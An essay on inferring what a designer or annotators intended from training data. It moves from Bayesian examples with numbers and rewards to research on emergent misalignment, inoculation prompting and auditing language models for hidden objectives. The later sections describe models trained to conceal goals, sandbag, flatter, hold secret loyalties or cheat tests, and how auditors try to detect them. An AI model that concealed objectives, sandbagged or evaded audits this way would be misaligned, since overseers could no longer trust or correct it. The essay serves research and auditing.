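Suppose the designer adds a fifth example, 10, to 16, 8, 2 and 64. The new number is even but isn't a power of two. If the designer never makes mistakes, the intended rule can't be "powers of two". If the designer sometimes makes mistakes, we have to decide whether the 10 is one or a sign that the designer wanted something else.

Suppose each example has probability e of being a random number from 1 to 100 instead of a draw from the intended set. A designer who wanted even numbers would produce 10 about one time in 50. One who wanted powers of two would produce 10 only if it came up as a random number, which has probability e/100.

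| Probability of a slip (e) | Odds after 16, 8, 2 and 64 | Odds after 10 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 to 1 for powers of two | Powers of two ruled out |
| 0.0001 | 4,800 to 1 for powers of two | 4 to 1 for even numbers |
| 0.05 | 4,400 to 1 for powers of two | 113 to 1 for powers of two |

The same five numbers support opposite conclusions depending on how careful we think the designer is. The two rules are equally well supported when the designer's error rate, e, is about 0.0004, or one mistake in 2,400 examples. Few people could say from experience whether a designer's rate is above or below that.

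We can also infer the error rate. If 0.05 and 0.0001 are equally likely at the start, the five numbers favour powers of two by about 53 to 1, because a careless designer who wanted powers of two explains them much better than the alternatives. But this only works if slips are random. If the designer wrongly believed that 10 was a power of two, they would keep repeating the mistake, and further examples that included several 10s would look like increasingly strong evidence that the designer wanted 10 in the set.

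### Examples chosen to teach

People who want someone to learn a rule don't usually pick examples at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who chooses helpful examples and a learner who knows that the teacher is doing so. For data d and a rule h,

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

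The teacher prefers data that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α sets how strong that preference is. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the rule. The researchers set α to 1 throughout. Because the two equations depend on each other, they start with random sampling and alternate between the equations until the results stop changing.

Suppose the rule is either "powers of two" or "even numbers", with equal priors, and the teacher can show either 8 or 10. A teacher of powers of two has to show 8. A teacher of even numbers who picks at random shows 8 half the time, so a learner who sees 8 favours powers of two by 2 to 1. A helpful teacher of even numbers would anticipate this and show 10 three times out of four. A learner who takes that into account favours powers of two by 4 to 1 after seeing 8. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the odds to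 6 to 1, then 8 to 1, and so on without limit. In the limit, a learner who sees only 8 concludes that the rule is powers of two, because a helpful teacher of even numbers would have shown 10.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 73 students in a game about rectangles on a board. Eighteen of the students taught first. They saw a rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess where it was. Allowing for the size of each area, 87% of the points they marked inside were in the corners, and 97% of the points outside were in the band nearest the edge. Students who believed a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners. Those who had picked points themselves, without knowing the rectangle, showed no significant tendency to do this.

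The examples people use to teach can depend on one another. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, by giving strings that match or don't match, and found that their examples came in clusters. It also gives a proof of concept for adding reasoning about the teacher's choices to an existing learning algorithm.

If a designer chose examples to teach, an investigator can learn from the ones left out. A helpful teacher who wanted to teach either primes or odd numbers, and realised that a learner might confuse the two, would have included 2 or 9. The six labelled examples, 3, 5, 7, 4, 6 and 8, include neither. This suggests that the designer never considered the confusion, but it doesn't tell us which rule the designer had in mind.

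It is risky for a learner to assume that examples were chosen to teach it when they weren't. If someone who wanted even numbers picked 8 at random, a learner who assumed the example was chosen to teach would become almost certain of the wrong rule, while one who expected random examples would favour it by only 2 to 1. Most large training sets are records of what people wrote, bought or photographed, and the people who made them weren't trying to teach a model anything.

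### A stated reward as evidence

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat this reward as evidence of the designer's intention rather than a direct statement of it. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind and checked that it worked in them, so it may not show what the designer wants in other situations.

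The example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths instead of grass. The designer gives each type of terrain a weight, and the reward for a route is the sum of the weights of the cells it crosses. This sum is w·φ, where w lists the weights and φ lists the number of cells of each terrain on the route. The designer never thinks of lava, and there is none on the training map.

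Let w̃ be the weights she writes down, w* the ones that would express what she wants, and φ̃ the average terrain counts for a robot that follows w̃ on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour is, by her own standards, on that map:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the ones she wanted:

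P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every reward the designer could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of her choices add up to 1. The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whichever reward she writes. The lava weight in w is therefore always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the probabilities, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of how she meant to weight lava, even if it gives lava a specific weight.

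The robot still has to decide how to act when it is uncertain. Suppose it loses one point per step. The direct route takes eight steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes ten. To the robot, lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points per cell, with equal probability. The direct route then scores −28, −8 or +12, which averages −8, while the detour always scores −10. A robot that maximises its average score therefore crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

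In their simulations, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, the test maps were 5% lava, and they measured how often the robot touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one gave the same reading for lava as for the target, and the other gave the same reading for lava as for grass. In the harder versions, it had only 50 raw measurements for each cell and no feature for lava. Their method did substantially better than following the stated reward literally. Both approaches did worse when the designer based her reward on a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The robot that followed the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The difficulty for the robot that used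 their method was finding a weighted sum of its raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's output, and working out how uncertain that sum was.

The version with two sensors resembles the network that sorted stars and moons by location instead of shape. If a system detected that both rules fit its training data, it could abstain from classifying a star in an unfamiliar corner.

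Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out several of the method's serious limits. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The rewards have to be simple weighted sums, the right one has to be among the candidates, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem many times. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether people write rewards the way the formula assumes.

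The formula also assumes that the stated reward works well in the setting it was written for. The cost label in the hospital algorithm never did, because ranking patients by cost was a poor way to find the sickest. Anyone who applied inverse reward design to that label would conclude that its developer approved of the ranking. The method can flag inputs that the designer never considered, but it can't detect her mistakes on the inputs she did consider.

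### What people want and what they get wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an investigator can't avoid these assumptions by collecting more data and choosing the simplest explanation. They consider an observer who tries to learn what a person wants by watching what she does. Her *reward function* R describes what she wants, and her *planner* p, which includes her biases and mistakes, turns R into actions. The observer sees only her behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

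They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. *Learning human preferences*, a later post on the same problem, calls this complete black-box knowledge. Even so, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because each one can be paired with a planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour.

The same thing happens with labels, where the intended function is what the labeller wants and the planner is how the labeller works. All four people in this table would label the nineteen numbers from 2 to 20 identically, with "yes" for odd numbers and "no" for even.

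| What the labeller wants to mark "yes" | How the labeller works |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Gets every label right |
| Primes | Writes "no" if 2 divides the number and "yes" otherwise |
| Even numbers | Always swaps "yes" and "no" |
| Nothing in particular | Copies the answers from a list |

Plus and quus give different answers for some numbers that nobody has added yet, so a further sum could tell them apart. The labeller has already answered every possible question in this table, so no further answer could show which computation was intended.

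Preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward favours the wrong combinations, as Armstrong and Mindermann show using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, to measure simplicity. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour can be run to produce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few more lines of code can turn a program for the behaviour into a combination that nobody would believe, so some unbelievable combinations are close to the simplest possible explanation. In one, a person wants nothing and acts that way anyway; in another, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does; in a third, she wants the opposite and always picks the option she likes least.

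Simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour from its opposite either. If we reverse both what she wants and how she pursues it, the explanation still predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. An observer who chose the reversed explanation would help her get what she hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality that people answer differently across cultures, between individuals and even from one day to the next.

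That conjecture is open to dispute. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might represent her real wants and habits, just as the shortest program for the planets' positions might use the law of gravity. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones. The proof treats two explanations as equally simple if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, but a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a gap of ten bits would make the shorter explanation about a thousand times as likely. It is harder to rule out the explanation that she wants the opposite and chooses the worst option, because "choose the best" and "choose the worst" take about equally long to write.

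Another objection is that the argument proves too much. We could also split the history of the universe in absurd ways, for example into laws that produce the whole history and starting conditions that do nothing, and physicists don't worry about this. But physicists mostly want predictions, which are the same however we divide the history between laws and starting conditions. The choice of split wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to predict a labeller's next label either, but it matters to an investigator who wants to know the intention, because the intention is one of the two parts being separated.

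Logically, the argument applies in full to labels, but the practical situation is often better. The assumption that the designer wanted exactly these labels is often nearly true, whereas the assumption that a person wants exactly what she does is a terrible one for someone who keeps missing her train. We can also rule out some rows of the table with assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute. For example, if we assume that labellers are right more often than they are wrong, we can rule out the row in which they swap every answer.

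That assumption doesn't rule out the labeller who wants primes but only checks for division by 2, because she is right on sixteen numbers out of nineteen. A stronger assumption would be that mistakes are independent slips with a 5% chance each. A labeller who wanted primes would then have to slip three times, on 2, 9 and 15, so the nineteen labels would be 19³, or about 6,900, times more likely if she meant "odd" than if she meant "prime". If she does have the bad habit, the investigator will be almost certain of the wrong answer, and more certain with every label. The hospital's cost label was a consistent error of this kind. Both "the developer wanted to forecast spending" and "the developer wanted to find sick patients and used spending as a stand-in" fit every record, and the first is simpler.

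Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't get from observation alone. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them would be enough.

They also consider looking inside the person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" stands for that. For training data, the equivalent of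 Alice is the labeller, not the trained model. Examining the network may reveal which rule it learned from the labels, but the network doesn't contain the labeller's reasons for writing them.

### Evidence beyond the labels

To infer the intention, an investigator should therefore look for evidence that separates what people wanted from the mistakes they made, starting with the written labelling instructions. If labellers were told to mark a number when only 1 and the number itself divide it, "odd" is very unlikely to be the intended rule, and a "yes" for 9 looks like a mistake. Instructions are most useful with a record of where labellers departed from them and why. But they have the same weakness as a stated reward, because somebody wrote them with particular cases in mind. The instruction "predict next year's spending" would have confirmed the wrong intention for the hospital algorithm.

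Rejected examples can be more informative than the ones the designer kept. Suppose a log shows that the designer looked at 2, 8, 10, 16, 22 and 64, and rejected 10 and 22. Both rejections were mistakes if the designer wanted even numbers, but all six decisions were correct if the designer wanted powers of two. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each number, the log is 19², or 361, times as likely if the designer wanted powers of two. This holds even if the designer came across the six numbers by chance, so the investigator doesn't need to assume strong sampling. The log should also record why each example was rejected, since people discard examples for being blurred, duplicated or too expensive to store.

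Labels from several people help to identify random slips. If three people independently label 9 and each has a 5% chance of slipping, all three will slip only once in 8,000 times. When all three label it "prime", either somebody wanted 9 in the set or the labellers share a misunderstanding. We can better tell which by including labellers who learned the task in different ways, or who use a different method, such as trial division instead of judging by eye.

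The investigator could also ask the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to using their method well, since a robot that can ask about gold doesn't have to avoid it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that starts with a stated reward and then asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain. The questions should be about specific cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava study, assumes that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. Such a designer may recognise the right answer for a case without being able to state the rule.

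A question helps identify the intention when the leading candidates imply different answers. Asking whether 15 should count may settle whether the designer meant "prime" or "odd", while asking about 11 would not help because it is both. For the hospital algorithm, an investigator could describe Anna, who is sicker, and Ben, who will cost more, and ask the developer which of them should get the nurse. The answer would be more useful than another million billing records, because those records would fit both accounts of what the developer wanted.

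Answers to questions are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them. To learn anything from the designer's reply, the investigator has to assume that she understood the question and was trying to answer it truthfully. That is a normative assumption, though a much safer one than assuming that she never used a bad label. The investigator should also let her say that she doesn't know. If she had never thought about patients who are very ill but cost little, an investigator who forced her to choose would record a decision she made during the interview as her intention when she built the model.

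## How well can intentions be recovered from language-model training data?

Asking about intentions works best when a model has a single designer. The training data for a language model combine the work of thousands of people, and an investigator could question very few of them. Much of this work consists of *preference labels*, for which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers train models on these choices, often through a *reward model*, which predicts the response people would pick. The developer may have wanted helpful and harmless answers, but the data usually record the annotators' choices without their reasons.

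### Turning choices back into principles

In *constitutional AI*, a developer writes a list of principles (a constitution), and a language model uses them to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with the annotators' choices p and look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(p, p_M(c)).

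Here p_M(c) stands for the choices a language model M makes when it follows the constitution c, and agreement is the share of pairs on which the model and the annotators pick the same response. To find c, the researchers have a language model propose principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles, keep one from each group and test it on the data. The final constitution contains the principles with the largest surplus of right predictions over wrong ones.

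The method works fairly well on rules that the researchers planted themselves. The 30 pairs in one dataset followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the planted rules.

There is no answer key for human choices, and a high agreement score can mislead. Findeis and colleagues took 648 pairs, each labelled by four people, and made a second version of the set with every label reversed. A language model with no constitution agreed with 27% of the reversed labels, so it must have agreed with about 73% of the originals. A useless constitution could therefore score about 73% on the original data, because the model's preferences already match most of the annotators' preferences.

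The reversed labels are a better test because the model has to go against its default preferences to match them. A constitution drawn from 65 reversed pairs raised agreement on 65 new pairs from 27% to 66%. With 324 pairs in each half, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The constitutions evidently captured information about the labels, but the model still got more than a third of them wrong.

A principle can also predict labels without having guided the people who chose them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to. If visitors had always picked the more accurate answer, and that answer was the longer one in 57% of pairs, the principle would score 57% even though nobody cared about length. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show which principles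 the annotators used, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

At best, this method recovers the labelling function. Even a perfect account of the annotators' reasons wouldn't establish what the developer intended. If annotators did favour long answers, a developer who wanted concise ones would regard the labels as faulty.

### What the pairs can and can't measure

The choice of responses to compare also limits what the labels can reveal. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will show whether people like formality.

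To find the measurable preferences, the researchers represent each response in a pair as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, for example "uses emojis". The researchers look at the labels only after this, to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

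They applied the method to seven datasets. In two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's designers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. The preferences that annotators could express therefore differed between the two datasets, whatever the annotators believed.

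The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model, which is much harder to interpret, scored 0.766. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The gap is good evidence that the features capture something people noticed, although chance could account for more than half of the matches.

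An investigator could easily misread a description of what annotators prefer. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. This suggests that annotators objected to the irrelevance rather than to environmentalism, as does the fact that 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The labels fit "penalise sustainability" and "penalise irrelevant material" about equally well, but a reward model that learned the first rule would also mark down a good answer to a question about sustainable farming.

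Datasets can also conflict. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, responses that refused a request lost 31 points, and the refused requests were often toxic. A developer who mixes the two sets gives the model conflicting labels, and the mixture doesn't indicate which ones the developer agrees with.

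Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which an unsafe answer had beaten a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) and hardly changed its other scores. The researchers used the method to find these labels, but they decided for themselves that the labels were wrong. Someone who wanted to know what the site's visitors like would call the same labels correct.

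Developers can also put a pattern into the data without intending or noticing it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies the datasets that developers use to turn a general language model into an assistant. These datasets combine many sources, each included for its own purpose. In one case, examples that taught a model to reject false claims also led it to reject true ones. Removing those examples, or adding others in which the assistant accepts true claims, reduced the problem. So even when an investigator can trace a behaviour to particular training examples, which is sometimes possible, the developer may not have intended it.

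### The same code for a different reason

Preference labels don't record the annotators' reasons. In another group of experiments, researchers add a reason to the training data and observe what changes. The best-known of these began with Betley and colleagues' 2025 discovery of *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

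*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that study. In one, the assistant gave secure code in response to the same requests. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request explains the insecure code without assuming malice.

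We can put that suggestion in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a well-meaning assistant lets a security flaw through in 5% of ordinary tasks, while a malicious one plants a flaw in 95%. Each insecure answer to an ordinary request then favours "malicious" by 19 to 1. If the user asked for a flaw, both assistants would supply one, so the answer favours neither. The same insecure code could come from either assistant, and a sentence stating its purpose removes most of the evidence that the assistant is malicious.

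The experiment is relevant to underdetermination because training on identical outputs led to different behaviour on new questions. But the datasets weren't identical, because the users' requests differed and those are part of the model's input. A model could learn "supply what the user asks for" from one set and "supply something worse" from the other without representing anybody's purpose. The calculation also leaves out an assistant that is merely bad at security. The code is consistent with such an assistant, so something else must explain why training produced hostility instead of carelessness.

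The purpose expressed in the teaching data belongs to the users in the examples, so it isn't the developer's either. The researchers built both datasets to see what a model would learn from them.

### Telling the model what to expect

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a sentence to the training examples to stop a model from generalising an unwanted trait. They put the sentence in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation, and remove it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Afterwards, it answered other questions in Spanish and capitals too. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model instead answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals,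 the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

The answers fit "use Spanish", "use capitals" and "use both", much as the six labelled numbers fit both "prime" and "odd". The added sentence changed which of these rules the model applied elsewhere. In a smaller model, the effect varied with the system prompt. The instruction about Spanish led to capitalised English in 35% of answers under one neutral prompt and 75% under another.

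The same technique works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples, and the model still wrote insecure code but became much less hostile elsewhere. A sentence that mentioned subtle errors in the code also helped, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not, so the content of the sentence matters.

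This is a problem for the idea that models recover the developer's intention from such statements. The prompt works even though it misstates the developer's purpose, since no developer who uses it wants a malicious assistant.

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations for this. The first is that the prompt "explains away" malice that the model would otherwise infer from the data. They propose this partly because emergent misalignment also followed from training on harmless examples in which the assistant declared unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The second is that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so if the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

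One experiment favours the account based on surprise. The researchers first trained a model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" during this second round limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The name isn't a reason to speak Spanish, but the earlier training had made Spanish predictable from it. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which neither account explains.

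### What the stated purpose leaves behind

Later work has shown that stating a purpose in the training data doesn't stop a model from learning the unwanted behavior. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they framed each question as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o, an older model, hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

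They call this *conditional misalignment*, and found it after other attempts to dilute bad data.

| Training data | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% when the user is bored on a road trip | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer has to be a Python string |
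| Insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% when the question is for a class |

In the recipe data, a dish was poisonous if and only if it contained fish or seafood. These data are also consistent with a rule of being hostile to bored fishermen, though nobody told the model to follow it. A test that never mentions the sea wouldn't detect that rule.

Inoculation leaves similar traces. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples that lead a model to claim to be Hitler, together with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the training prompt, they did so almost every time. Even the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the claim back at substantial rates, though the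 results varied a lot between training runs.

That last result counts against the idea that the model treats the sentence as a reason, because the opposite instruction should then suppress the behaviour. It seems more likely that training ties the behaviour to a context, and that anything resembling the context can bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. Prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly also produced internal activations closer to those of the training prompt. The similarity in activations predicted how strongly a prompt revived the behaviour better than comparisons of the text alone.

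*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to contain the behaviour with an invented token instead of ordinary words. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on risky advice, every related cue they tried raised misalignment. Denying what the prompt said, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still brought out the behaviour. The cues had made no difference before that fine-tuning, so their wording alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment.

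The leak is smaller when training conditions are closer to those companies use. In most of these experiments, the model learned from answers written by another model. When GPT-4.1 instead learned from wrong trivia answers it had produced itself under the inoculation prompt, that exact prompt led to misalignment in about 12% of answers, down from about 22%. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning led to none. The same change helped only one of two other models.

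What a model learns from fine-tuning also depends on what it was like beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test questions. This may help explain why training on insecure code makes a model hostile instead of merely careless. In Bayesian terms, the result depends heavily on the model's prior, and the developer's purpose is not part of the calculation.

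### Hidden goals with an answer key

Marks and colleagues tested whether outsiders could work out what a model had been trained to do, which none of the experiments above did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one team trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

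One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have differed from the others in other ways. The data may also have been unusually helpful. Following Marks and colleagues, AuditBench trains some of its models on documents that describe the planted behaviour. Finding such a document is much easier than inferring a rule from labels. The training data for the hospital algorithm, by contrast, contained costs but no document describing the developer's goal.

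The same kind of model is hard to audit without the training data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a version built on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The biases the model exploits are fictional, so a reviewer can't recognise them from the outputs alone, and the paper reports that standard techniques detect them 0% of the time.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. To imitate outside evaluators, the organisers hid the training data and methods and barred the auditors from working out which original models the test models came from. Sheshadri and colleagues report that seeing only the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify the underperforming ones.

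AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which allows many more trials. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. The designers also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It never had access to the training data.

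| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many versions written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| A way to make the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's replies, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
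| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools listed below ordinary chat did best, and they don't require access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess.

Access to the weights helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. In one of the easier models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder that picked out features related to regulation. The agent often had good evidence but couldn't use it. For example, features related to the format of programming contests suggested that one model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and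 missed the cheating.

Some tools also recovered information about the missing training data. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training data. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

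The difficulty depended heavily on how the designers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from descriptions and had weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their hard cases may be easier than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model.

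These games test whether an auditor can find what training instilled. The designers chose a behaviour, confirmed that the model showed it, and used it as the answer key, so the intended and learned functions matched by construction, at least for that behaviour. In a real audit, the two may differ. If an auditor finds that a company's model subtly promotes itself, another of the planted behaviours, the company may have wanted that, or its annotators may have rewarded confident answers. Either could produce the same model.

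AuditBench has a small version of this problem. Llama had some quirks before anyone planted a new one, and an agent that reports one of them gets no credit, even though the report is true. The benchmark can mark the report wrong only because its designers know which quirk they meant to plant.

### Published specifications

AI companies have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents give outsiders evidence that labels can't provide. A specification can state which principle should take priority when two conflict, and it can cover requests that no annotator has seen. It also gives an investigator grounds for calling a label mistaken. If a developer's specification requires models to refuse certain dangerous requests, the LMArena votes against such refusals are poor evidence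 of what that developer wants.

A published document is still indirect evidence of what the designers intended. Like labelling instructions, it reflects the cases its writers had in mind, and it may omit commercial aims. Under Turner's test, it counts as a specification only if the company would revise the model to fit it.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for cases where model specifications don't determine what a model should do. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from twelve leading models. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios.

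The study attributes the trouble to principles that contradict each other, passages that are open to different readings, and passages that are too coarse to separate a good response from a poor one. Contradictions are the most serious problem for anyone trying to recover an intention. Suppose a specification requires a model to answer medical questions fully and also never to give information that could help someone harm themselves. If a nurse asks for the lethal dose of a common drug, either answering or refusing breaks a rule, and if the company has never considered the case, there may be no intended answer.

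Disagreement between models is an easy way to find unclear passages in a specification, because it doesn't need an answer key, but it is an imperfect sign. Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, even if each company's specification is clear. Models may also agree about an ambiguous passage because they share a habit from similar training data. And somebody has to judge whether a response violates the specification, which is hardest where the text is unclear.

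The study recommends that developers use the scenarios with the most disagreement to clarify their documents. That should help with future models, but an investigator studying an older model needs the version of the documents that applied when the developer trained it.
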